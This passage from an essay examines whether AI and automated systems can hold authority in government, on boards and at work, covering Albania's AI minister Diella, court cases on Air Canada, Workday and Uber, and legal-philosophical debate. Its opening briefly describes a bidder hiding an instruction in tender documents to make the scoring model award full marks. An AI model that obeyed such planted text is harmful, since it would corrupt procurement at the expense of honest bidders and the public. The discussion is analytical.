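A language model also creates new opportunities for corruption. A bidder might hide a sentence in its documents telling the model to award full marks. Developers can defend against this, but the attempt is much cheaper than a bribe and less risky for the bidder. Whoever controls the model's instructions could also favour a firm in every tender at once, so someone who wanted to rig 50 tenders might need to corrupt only one administrator instead of 50 panels. Kayser-Bril similarly warns that Diella could allow corruption on a new scale.

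Centralisation also makes scoring easier to audit. An auditor could remove the firms' names from 1,000 old bids and run them through the system again to see whether the scores changed, which nobody can do with a committee. If the government let outsiders run such tests and published the results, Diella might well make evaluation less corrupt, though it would do little about the officials who write the tender conditions.

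Diella's inability to take a bribe helps little if people doubt AKSHI, the agency that runs it. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, citing the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, reports that anti-corruption prosecutors ordered house arrest for AKSHI's general director and her deputy. Investigators suspect that officials used pressure, threats and illegal tricks to steer contracts worth several million euros to friendly companies. The allegations concern the agency's contracts, and nobody is reported to have tampered with Diella. Rama has defended the agency, saying that its digital services ended the queues at government offices.

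Prime Minister Edi Rama has also jokingly called Diella his daughter and stressed its loyalty. Loyalty to him is an odd quality to praise in a system that is supposed to judge bids for government contracts impartially.

### Questioned, dismissed or punished

The opposition calls Diella propaganda and says it could help the government hide corruption. It also objects that a machine cannot take responsibility for its choices, because nobody can question, dismiss or punish it.

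Anyone can question a chatbot such as Diella, and it will probably answer, but its answer commits nobody unless an official stands by it. A human minister is committed by what she says and may lose her job if she misleads parliament.

The government can also switch Diella off. This protects the public from further mistakes, as dismissing a bad minister would, but the prospect does not make anyone more careful. Punishment makes even less sense, because the state would have to pay any fine a court imposed on Diella.

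The critics are therefore mostly right about Diella, but their points apply equally to a spreadsheet. Governments use spreadsheets to compare bids without losing accountability, because an official answers for the result. The objection holds only if nobody answers for Diella, and the decree assigns that responsibility to Rama.

Rama's responsibility may mean little in practice. Like the British officer who answers for a benefits computer, he need not know why the system rejected a particular bid. Parliament can question him or vote him out, but his Socialist Party has a secure majority after its fourth election win in a row, and no parliament is likely to bring down a government over a contract for €60,000 worth of school desks.

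A human procurement minister would make accountability easier, because a prime minister can dismiss one minister and keep the rest of the government. With Diella in the post, members of parliament can complain to Rama about a bad contract, but they have no human minister whose resignation they could realistically demand. Naming a senior official as responsible for each tender would improve accountability more than holding the prime minister responsible for all of them.

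### What a title can add

Suppose Diella rejects the cheaper of two bids to supply desks. If Rama had the power to reject the bid and is accountable for doing so, his office makes the decision binding on the firm, whatever the software is called. If nobody is accountable for the rejection, calling the software a minister does not make the decision binding.

Even the first possibility assumes too much. The town is buying the desks, so it would normally award the contract, and making Rama responsible for Diella does not give either of them that power. Someone with authority to act for the town would have to adopt the result, and then defend it if the firm complained.

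Someone could defend the title with Raz's view that political authorities normally need actual power over people. If firms accept Diella's rulings because it is called a minister, the title might help settle disputes that would otherwise drag on. But firms would be deferring to a power that Diella does not have. The cheaper firm might also give up too soon because it thinks a minister ruled against it, when it should ask who at the town hall wrote the condition about five schools.

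### Could an AI system hold an office?

Albania could try to make Diella a real minister by amending its constitution. That takes 93 votes in parliament, more than the Socialists have on their own.

The holder of a legal position does not always have to be human. In many countries a trust company can serve as a trustee. It owns assets, beneficiaries can sue it, and a court can replace it. Parliament could give Diella most of what the Constitutional Court found missing, including legal personality, a budget and a staff.

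A trust company, however, also has directors who understand its duties and shareholders who lose money when it breaks them. Diella's budget would be public money, so taxpayers would compensate a wrongly rejected bidder and, as far as anyone knows, Diella would lose nothing it cared about. Its staff could be careful and face dismissal if they weren't, but then they would answer for its decisions and would in practice hold the office that Diella held on paper.

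This could change. AI systems can already give reasons for a decision and respond to objections, and a future system might have something of its own at stake. To answer to people in Darwall's sense, it would have to recognise that they are entitled to hold it to its duties. Whether it could do that is a harder question than whether it could do the job, and a constitutional amendment would not settle it.

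The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an AI system joins a company board. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. At the time, Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allowed only natural persons to serve on boards, although the fund also has its own statute. Unless a special rule made an exception, SKAI's vote was legally only advice.

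The difference would matter in a close vote. Suppose eight human directors split evenly over buying a mine, nobody has a casting vote, and the AI system votes in favour. The board has approved the purchase only if the system's vote counts, in which case the fund buys the mine and is bound by the contract like any other buyer. If the mine proves worthless, the fund could try to recover its loss from directors who had been careless. Company law often excuses those who voted against, which leaves the four who voted in favour, and they could point out that their votes alone would not have approved the purchase. Nobody could recover anything from the AI system, although it cast the deciding vote. The board could avoid the problem by hearing the system's recommendation first and letting only the human directors vote.

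## Companies that give orders through software

A company can put software in charge much more easily than Albania's government could. No constitution reserves a company's powers for citizens, so it can usually let a program draw up rotas, answer customers or sift job applications without asking anyone's permission. But a company has less authority to pass on, because it can give orders mainly to people who have agreed to work for it, while HMRC can impose duties on any taxpayer.

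### What an employer may order

Employment contracts seldom list every task, so the law lets employers fill the gaps with instructions. In English law an employee must obey lawful and reasonable orders that fall within her job. A supermarket can tell a shelf-stacker in the morning to work on the tills that day, but it can't tell her to paint the manager's house. An employee may also refuse an order that would put her in serious danger. In *Ottoman Bank v Chakarian* (1930), a bank ordered an Armenian clerk to stay in Constantinople, where he had good reason to fear that Turkish forces would kill him, and the Privy Council held that he did not have to obey.

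An order can meet these conditions whether a manager or a scheduling program composed it. The parties to a contract can agree on almost any way of setting shifts, so a company can more easily show that its authority includes deciding how to produce its orders. German law bars machines from exercising official discretion but has no matching ban for private employers. Section 106 of its trade code requires an employer to use reasonable discretion when deciding what work an employee does, where and when. But labour courts look mainly at whether the result is fair, not at how the employer reached it, so a well-designed program could probably comply.

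A company answers to courts for breaking its contracts, to regulators for breaking particular laws, and to its owners for nearly everything else. The owners may want the opposite of what the workers want. Shareholders will complain about a scheduling program that loses money, but they may not complain about one that saves money by giving staff only a day's notice of their shifts. Governments, by contrast, answer to voters, who are at least sometimes the same people who receive the tax notices.

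Courts have narrowed this gap a little by borrowing from public law. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer had vanished from a ship, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that BP had not formed that opinion properly. An employer with this kind of power must consider what is relevant and reach a rational conclusion, much as a government minister must. If a company dismissed someone for fraud after receiving a score from software, an English court could therefore ask whether the company had formed any opinion of its own about her.

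### An airline disowns its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. He paid about C$1,640 to fly between Vancouver and Toronto and then applied for the refund. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

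In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have checked another page of the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known whether to believe that page or the chatbot. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

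Newspapers and law firms often cite Moffatt v. Air Canada as proof that companies are responsible for their AI systems. The ruling supports that view, although a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. It shows much less about authority, because the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for carelessly misinforming a customer but did not hold that the chatbot had changed the refund policy. The chatbot's statements also put Moffatt under no duty. If it had told him to fly on Tuesday, he could have flown on Wednesday or stayed at home.

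Moffatt still did better than Pintarich, who had also relied on a computer-generated message. Moffatt only had to show that Air Canada had published the answer and that he had reasonably believed it, not that anyone at the company had made a decision.

### Does the vendor act for the employer?

Air Canada ran its own website, but employers often rent the software that screens applicants, and the vendor may know far more than they do about how it ranks people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from the American company Workday, and every one of them turned him down. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, 55 minutes after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

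Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. But American anti-discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was one. She reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of hiring, choosing whom to reject and whom to advance. She contrasted this with a program that applies an employer's own criteria by rote. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it found candidates for employers.

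Her distinction matches the one between a messenger and a delegate. If a hospital sets the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the software delivers the hospital's decision, but if the software predicts from 10,000 past applications who will do well, it supplies a decision that nobody at the hospital made. When a public body delegates, the usual question is whether it was allowed to. In Mobley's case, delegation instead makes the delegate answerable to the person it rejected.

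It is sensible to hold the vendor of hiring software partly responsible. A bakery that rejects 12 people over 40 cannot tell from its own records whether the software disfavours older applicants. A vendor with 1,000 such customers has 12,000 rejections to examine, and can correct the fault for every customer. But the employer should remain liable too, since it chose the software and could have interviewed someone the software ranked low.

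In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The order was preliminary and did not decide whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software had disadvantaged older applicants.

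Even if Mobley wins, the rejections were not orders, because an employer has no authority over job applicants. It is merely free, within the law, not to hire them. But a company can use the powers its workers have accepted by contract, including the power to stop them from working.

### Two employees in Kraków

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers after accusing them of fraud, and they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and Uber said that two members of its risk team then took the final step. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so whether it applied depended largely on what those two people did.

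According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the district court that specialists investigated each signal and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nothing suggested that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth, which made it plausible that a person had really taken part in that decision.

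The two courts heard much the same description of the procedure, but the appeal judges wanted evidence that somebody had followed it. Requiring such evidence also helps with the problem of an English father who suspects that no official read a refusal before signing it. The company has the records, so it should have to show what its reviewers did. An interview is imperfect evidence, since an employee could phone a driver, read out an accusation and close the account regardless. But it does give the driver a chance to explain, for example, that he took a detour because of roadworks.

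Uber also refused to tell the drivers how its system worked, because fraudsters and competitors might exploit the information. The court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on this and two related rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies had to disclose which factors their systems considered and roughly how they weighted them, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. But the court limited this duty to solely automated decisions. Metikoš prefers the Austrian regulator's broader reading, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person makes it. Like Britain's Article 22C, the court's narrower reading gives companies an incentive to add a human reviewer so that they owe the driver less.

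The drivers did not get an explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*, a statement by the drivers' union. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency, reports that the penalties concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

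### The €825 million fine

A separate complaint by 171 French drivers led to a much larger sum. The French data protection regulator received it in 2020 and passed the investigation to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). On 17 August 2026, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber committed two violations by making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about these decisions. Uber has since ended both violations.

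The AP reasoned that blocking a driver's account significantly affects him because he cannot earn money through Uber without it. The AP also found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. Uber denies part of this, and Sterling gives its answers in the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

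| Uber's measure | Finding | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure for fraud | Court of Appeal, 2023: no proof of real human review for three of four drivers | Two employees investigated and agreed |
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | AP, 2026: no human involved | Suspensions were usually brief |
| Permanent closure for low customer ratings | AP, 2026: sometimes no human involved | It never automated permanent closures |

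IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that courts and regulators will look to this case for the boundary between real and token review. The 2023 judgment is probably a better guide, because if the AP is right that nobody took part, its decision does little to show how much a person has to do. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's summary, dated 8 October 2026, records no final judicial decision. The appeal could clarify the boundary if Uber produces evidence of reviewers and the judges have to assess their work.

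Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But the fine also covers other years and an unpublished number of temporary suspensions, so dividing it by 126, which gives about €6.5 million a driver, overstates the amount per affected driver. The AP also took Uber's size into account when setting the fine. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a maximum of 4%.

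None of this money goes to the drivers. A fine makes the company answer to the public, but a driver who lost a year's income still has to claim it separately. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation. Another foundation, WIE International, has already begun one about pay and the allocation of rides. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its claim, alleges that Uber unlawfully lets software decide who gets each ride and for how much. The foundation's economists provisionally estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, by an average of €7,508 a year. The court has yet to test these allegations, but they concern outputs that drivers receive every few minutes, whereas most drivers will never lose an account.

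### A person must take the decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22. Its article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account, including a short suspension. The directive has none of Article 22's exceptions for consent or contracts. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks.

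A platform could still hire someone to press "suspend" 400 times a day without reviewing the cases. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring enough staff with the training and authority to override the system, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. If a platform's software flags 3,000 drivers a day and each case takes ten minutes, it needs about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. That cost gives the platform a reason to raise the threshold for flagging drivers, which may help drivers more than the reviewers do. Emergencies are harder because the platform needs someone awake who can suspend a driver at once when a passenger reports at midnight that he is drunk.

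These rules on accounts protect self-employed workers as well as employees, which matters because courts keep disagreeing about whether Uber drivers are employees. The Amsterdam District Court (2021) held that drivers had employment contracts with Uber, which exercised "modern employer authority" over them through its app. The Court of Appeal overturned this on 27 January 2026. According to Dutch News' *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026), it held that the drivers could not be classed as employees as a group. Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026), in *The EU Platform Work Directive*, read the ruling more broadly, as a finding that drivers are independent contractors, and note the weight the court gave to signs of entrepreneurship such as the freedom to work for several platforms. The directive also requires countries to presume that platform workers are employees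 unless the platform proves otherwise.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and IO+ reported in late August that they were still doing so. Delay hurts drivers because an EU directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver cannot rely directly on article 10 against Uber, although courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The driver would still have the GDPR, unless the EU weakens it. PPC Land reports that a European Commission proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on automation alone even where a human could have made the decision.

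### Obey now, complain later

The human-decision rule mostly doesn't cover everyday instructions. An app can send a courier to a pizzeria or a warehouse worker to aisle 14 without a person making the decision, provided the company can explain such decisions afterwards. Whether these workers have a duty to comply, or only a prudent reason to, depends first on what they have agreed to.

If the courier is really self-employed and may decline any job, the platform has made her an offer. She may accept because refusing would lower her ranking, but that is the kind of reason a threat gives, though a much milder one than the bank robber's. A platform can't easily argue in court that its couriers are free to refuse jobs and also claim that they have a duty to obey it. Once she accepts the job, she does have a duty to deliver the pizza, because she promised to.

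The warehouse worker is an employee, and her contract includes a duty to follow reasonable instructions. If she thinks an instruction breaks the contract, American labour arbitrators expect her to follow it and file a grievance afterwards, a rule known as "obey now, grieve later". Harry Shulman, who arbitrated disputes between Ford and its union, explained in 1944 that a factory "is not a debating society" and that production cannot wait for the grievance procedure. A worker who turns out to be right can get back pay. The rule has an exception for dangerous orders, because back pay can't undo an injury.

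So accountability after the fact can be enough for a duty to obey, if a later remedy can repair the harm of obeying and the worker can realistically get it. A wasted walk to aisle 14 meets this condition, since the company pays for her time anyway. An instruction to lift a 60-kilogram crate alone does not, whoever gives it. Many app instructions fall between these, such as a shift change that makes a father miss his daughter's operation. Even if he later won a complaint, he would still have missed the operation. In such cases the company must be able to correct the instruction before he has to obey it. Otherwise, he has little more than a prudent reason to turn up.

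A sceptic could reply that ordinary managers' orders rest on no more than this. When a supervisor tells someone to stay late, her order is backed by a contract and, more remotely, by an employment tribunal. She may be passing on a target from head office that she did not choose and can't explain. Nobody concludes that her staff may ignore her, so the sceptic would ask why workers should be free to ignore the app.

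The reply is right about the law and about routine orders, but it overlooks that a decent supervisor can hear about the operation and change the shift on the spot, or refuse to pass the order on. A supervisor who only says "that's what the system wants" has given up this discretion, and her order carries no more authority than the app's. The comparison can also count against managers. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that many employers already rule their workers without answering to them, and a worker under such an employer gains nothing from learning that the software is no worse.

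A company could supplement its app with a phone line to a person who can change shifts, as a good supervisor can. It could also let an AI system hear the worker's excuse and change the shift itself, probably faster than a busy manager would. That seems enough for a missed shift, as long as the company honours what its system agreed to. Air Canada refused to honour what its chatbot had told a customer until a tribunal made it pay.

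## Can a machine's decision be made in the name of the public?

Governments rarely have anything like an employment contract with their citizens, so they usually justify their power by claiming to act for the public or in its name. Some legal philosophers think these claims are very different, and that a machine's decision could be made for the public but not in its name. If they are right, a statute can make a computer's output the act of a minister or a tax office without making it a decision of the public. The output would then lack much of the authority that the institution was supposed to give it.

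Suppose a county pays for home care for 5,000 disabled residents. Nurses used to visit them and decide how many hours of help each one needed. A program now decides this from medical records, and it has cut the hours of a woman with multiple sclerosis from 26 a week to 18. The elected council voted to buy the program, the law treats its output as the county's decision, and she can appeal to an official. These philosophers would say that this is still not enough for the decision to be made in the public's name.

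### Acting for people and acting in their name

Public institutions claim that their decisions are the citizens' own, according to *Reclaiming the Public*, a 2024 book by the legal scholars Dorfman and Harel. When a legislature sets a speed limit, for example, the citizens are supposed to be its authors. Dorfman and Harel argue that people under a legitimate ruler are in reality ruling themselves. Private authority doesn't need this claim, since a parent can choose a school on a child's behalf, and a boss can order her staff to follow a rota, without pretending that the child or the staff made the choice.

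Dorfman and Harel argue that a public decision must reflect the citizens' perspective, or at least be consistent with it, and must be attributable to the citizens, so that they are responsible for it. Legal attribution connects an output only to an agency, whereas Dorfman and Harel want to connect it to everyone the agency governs.

An official makes this connection by deferring to the people she represents. Thomas Bustamante, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, quotes its description of deference as a willingness to substitute their judgements for one's own. Suppose one of the county's nurses privately believes that relatives should look after disabled people, but the residents have long voted to pay for care so that disabled people can live independently. She defers if she sets her view aside and awards the hours that the residents' view supports. Because citizens disagree, Dorfman and Harel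 ask only for a sufficient match with the citizens' values taken as a whole. She may also interpret those values instead of following an opinion poll.

In this theory, better results cannot replace deference. Dorfman and Harel reject two common defences of public institutions, that they are more efficient than private ones and that they are more loyal to the general interest. Both defences rest on comparisons that a company or an AI system might later win. In an example from Bustamante's review, a man punches a stranger. Practically everyone agrees that he did wrong, but that doesn't entitle a private person to punish him, however fair the punishment would be.

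The example is convincing about punishment but less obviously extends to home care, where the woman may care more about getting the right number of hours than about who chose it. Dorfman and Harel extend it because they think people remain unfree if others make their community's laws and policies for them, even if they are free in their private dealings. Someone who follows Raz can disagree, since his test is how well people comply with the reasons they have, and who made the decision is not part of it.

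### From private prisons to algorithms

The argument started with prisons. In 2009 the Israeli Supreme Court struck down a law allowing private ones. Volokh (2026) recounts in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* that the court objected to the operator's economic motives, and would have objected even if the company treated inmates exactly as a public prison does.

Dorfman and Harel gave a different reason in *The Case Against Privatization*, arguing that a company's guards, even if they do everything the state orders, only conform to the order, and nobody can attribute their acts to the state. Punishment is meant to express condemnation of the crime, so a prison whose guards merely conform does not achieve its purpose. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they added that privatisation in general cuts the link between decisions and citizens, and so weakens the idea that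 citizens share responsibility for those decisions.

Harel then applied this thinking to AI with Gadi Perl, in *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* According to Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell (2024), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, which summarises the article, Harel and Perl argue that the agent responsible for an algorithm's decision is the algorithm and not the public. They accept that algorithms might decide better than judges or officials, but say that algorithms fail to tell people why. If software cannot defer, the argument can be set out in four steps:

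1. A public decision is one that somebody makes in the citizens' name.
2. To decide in their name, she must defer to them, putting their judgement in place of her own.
3. Software cannot defer, because it has no judgement of its own to set aside.
4. Therefore software's outputs are not public decisions, even if the law attributes them to a public body.

The third step is open to question. Dorfman and Harel also want public bodies to act without self-regard, and a simple program has none. The county could give a more capable system its care policy and a record of what residents have said and voted for, then check that the hours change when the policy does. Such a system might follow the residents' values more closely than a tired nurse would. Dorfman and Harel can reply that matching people's views is different from deferring to them, just as conforming to an order is different from carrying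 it out for the state. This reply preserves their argument, but it also means that no evidence about a system's behavior could count against that argument.

The book's last chapter, *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), relies on conditions that are easier to test. It argues that citizens must be able to understand, take part in and challenge public decisions, and that AI often fails to meet these conditions for lasting structural reasons. Bustamante notes that the book has shifted from the attitude an official should have towards citizens to the control citizens should have over officials. A program without the right attitude might still allow citizens that control.

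### Does the argument prove too much?

If a state pays the same pension to everyone over 67, the clerk who approves a claim only checks a date of birth. She does not ask what her fellow citizens value, and it would be worrying if she did. Parliament deferred to those values when it set the age and the amount. Her approval is surely a public decision, and a computer that checks the same date does the same job. An argument that the computer's approval is not a public decision therefore seems to apply to the clerk's as well.

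Dorfman and Harel could limit the claim to decisions that call for judgement. It would still count against the home-care program if nobody at the county chose the rule that cut 26 hours to 18. This limit resembles Germany's ban on automating discretion, but a German legislature can make exceptions to the ban, whereas no statute could make a decision public if Dorfman and Harel are right about what that requires.

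Even with this limit, the argument has to explain why human discretion passes the test. A nurse may follow her profession's habits or her trainer's example without thinking much about the county's voters. Göran Duus-Otterström and Andrei Poama make this kind of objection in a paper in the same journal issue as Harel and Perl. Duus-Otterström and Herlin-Karnell summarise that paper as finding that the arguments against private prisons apply equally to public ones, and that the state may be able to contract out some imprisonment while still acting in the public's name.

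Duus-Otterström and Poama write about prisons, so they answer the older argument and not the one about AI. The point that officials also fail to defer applies to software too. But a defender of private prisons can add that a company could hire guards as public-spirited as the state's, whereas a county cannot hire a public-spirited program in the same way. Duus-Otterström and Poama also doubt that the objection applies to prisons run without profit. A county that wrote its own program would similarly avoid complaints about a supplier's motives, but Harel and Perl would still object to the software.

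Volokh, an American law professor who regards the state as an instrument for protecting liberty, replies more generally that most supposedly fundamental objections to privatisation are objections to managing it badly. He asks critics to imagine a clever advocate who reads about each past failure and writes a contract that prevents it next time. If private prisons escape the rules that bind public ones, for example, a government can impose those rules by contract or statute. American courts already give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other prisoners.

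The same advocate could improve the home-care program by publishing how it works, holding a yearly vote on its priorities, and giving residents a quick appeal to someone who can restore their hours. All three conditions in Dorfman and Harel's chapter then look like requirements for a good system, which casts doubt on their claim that the failure is structural. Her improvements don't address deference, though, because they only make the program conform better.

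Fisher (2024), reviewing *Reclaiming the Public*, doubts that anyone can turn a multitude of individual choices into one collective voice, especially in today's deeply divided societies. If half the county wants more generous care and the other half wants lower taxes, there may be no shared view for a nurse or a program to follow. Fisher also worries that people lose the ability to dissociate themselves from what the state does. The woman who lost eight hours of care can at least say that the county did this to her, but on Dorfman and Harel's theory the decision was partly her own if it was genuinely public.

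Bustamante is friendlier to the theory but wants to add to it. He argues that citizens must also be able to hold their representatives to account after a decision, through real procedures that can lead to its reform. Dorfman and Harel agreed in their reply that this is essential. Their agreement helps the case for machines, because whether a decision is public then depends partly on the procedures around it, and less on what went on in the decision-maker's mind. A county can provide those procedures whether a nurse or a program set the hours.

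### What officials learn from each other

In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Frost (2024) traces the public character of decisions to how officials work together. She describes public administrations as communities of practice, whose members argue, criticise one another and share practical knowledge that they may never write down. These exchanges, along with their dealings with elected representatives, let them keep track of what a varied public wants. She argues that machine learning is largely incompatible with this kind of knowledge, and will probably remain so even if engineers overcome bias and opacity.

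Suppose three of the county's nurses notice that their assessment form gives too few hours to people whose illness comes and goes, if they happen to be well on the day of the visit. The nurses raise the problem at a staff meeting, their supervisor changes the form, and a councillor hears about it and asks for a bigger budget. Nobody could see this process by examining a single decision. After the county replaces the nurses, the program may make the same mistake for years, because no one on the staff meets enough residents to notice it.

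Frost's claim that machine learning inevitably weakens the public character of decisions seems too strong. The county could keep a few nurses to visit 200 randomly chosen residents a month and compare what they find. But counties often automate to save money, and a team that no longer decides anything is easy to cut. Her argument is most convincing against replacing a whole department. It doesn't show that the woman's 18 hours lack authority if the department still exists and is still learning.

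### Agencies that give up their expertise

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that in 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services decided to stop sending nurses to assess disabled people at home and hired a software company to automate decisions about their care. The system cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine. Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. In court, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the residents found and often lacked the expertise to find them. A court stopped the agency from using the system.

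Calo and Citron ask why an agency in cases like this should have the power at all, whereas lawyers usually ask how to restore the rights people had when humans decided. The US Constitution gives the making of laws to Congress and does not clearly provide for agencies that make rules and decide cases. The standard justification for these agencies is that the world is too complicated for legislators to manage in detail, so they hand power to bodies that can build expertise and respond quickly to change. An agency that relies on software it doesn't understand and can't adjust has given up both advantages and lost much of the justification for its power.

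Calo and Citron object to a different part of the derivative argument than Dorfman and Harel do. They doubt that the public body still deserves the authority it wants to pass on. Dorfman and Harel, who would be troubled even by an expert machine, doubt that a public body can make a machine's output its own in the way that matters.

The objection need not count against every tool that officials can't explain. Calo and Citron recommend that agencies choose tools that strengthen the reasons for having agencies, and they don't want to ban technology or abolish agencies. A program that shows a nurse which residents have recently been in hospital makes her better informed, but one that replaces her and leaves nobody able to question its results weakens the reasons for having the agency.

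An agency can also lose a justification for its authority and still keep that authority. Arkansas's legislature had given the department its powers, and they did not lapse when officials stopped understanding their software. A resident could say that the department no longer deserved those powers, but she would still need a court to overturn its decision.

### Thermometers and black boxes

Cary Coglianese thinks American law can accommodate agencies' use of AI. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023), he imagines an official who penalises a food company for storing perishable food too warm. She need not explain how a thermometer works if she can show that it is accurate. Similarly, an agency could justify an AI system by describing the type of algorithm, stating its objective and showing that it meets that objective at least as well as the current process.

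American courts have made this easier by deferring to agencies on technical matters. Coglianese cites a Supreme Court ruling that judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* ended the separate practice of deferring to agencies on what unclear statutes mean, but it did not address whether an instrument works.

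He also argues that automation can make government more accountable. An agency with thousands of staff can't be sure they all follow its policy, since some may be lazy or corrupt. Software follows the objective its designers set, and they have to state that objective precisely enough to express it mathematically. The public can then hold a small number of designers and overseers to account. Albania's experience suggests some caution, since a corrupt official also has more to gain from controlling a single system.

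The thermometer is a less helpful analogy for home care. Any good thermometer will give about the same reading in the same refrigerator, so the company can check the official's figure, but no instrument measures how many hours of help someone needs. An agency can compare the program's decisions with its nurses' decisions, but suppose the nurses had been giving people who live with relatives five hours a week too few. A program that learned from those decisions would copy the error and match the nurses closely. The comparison would show that automation had not made things worse, but it would not show that either the nurses or the program had been right.

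Still, even this modest test would probably have exposed the flaws in the Arkansas system, so Coglianese and Calo and Citron disagree less than they seem to. Coglianese defends what he calls a responsible automated state, and Arkansas was not one. They differ over what an agency needs to be expert in. Coglianese thinks it is enough for officials to know how to test a system. He mentions that the Veterans Administration uses AI to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide because it does this better than experienced psychiatrists. Respect for expertise would be a poor reason to refuse to use it. But an agency that can only test its system may not notice when conditions change and the last test no longer applies, so it also needs some people who understand the work itself.

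Coglianese admits that an automated government could lack empathy, and wants people to still be able to talk to a human who acknowledges their difficulties. That would be kind to the woman who lost eight hours, but her authority to demand an answer depends on whether the person she talks to can change the result.

### Who has the right to decide?

Much of the research on automated decisions is about whether they are fair. Stone and Mittelstadt object in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that scholars often propose statistical tests of fairness without asking whether anyone should have the power to make the decisions. Neither accuracy, as with Darwall's financial expert, nor public acceptance settles that question. If 80% of residents told a pollster that they would trust a retired actuary to assess care needs, she would still have no right to set anyone's hours of care.

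The county, unlike the actuary, already has that right. Stone and Mittelstadt's point therefore rules out defending the program on the grounds that it is accurate and people like it, but leaves open whether the county may use its power this way. The point matters more when automation creates a power nobody had before. Assessing every family in the county for the risk of child neglect would once have taken hundreds of social workers, so nobody did it. Software could do it in an afternoon, and the council might never have discussed whether it should be done.

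In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power must generally do so through a legitimate procedure and be the right people to hold it, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether both are true. The community can't judge this when the powerful are unable to explain how they decide, including what their software contributes. So the county owes an explanation to the whole community as well as to the woman. A letter explaining why she got 18 hours would not tell voters that the program gives less care to people in villages than to people in towns.

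In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that legitimate authority must be traceable through an unbroken chain of authorisation, and that for some decisions the chain must end in a human who is present in the act of deciding. These decisions, which they call the non-delegable core, involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgements that nobody could fully specify in advance. In their view, a machine cannot bear responsibility, so if the chain ends in a machine, nobody can answer for the decision. They do not claim that humans decide better.

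They reply to three objections:

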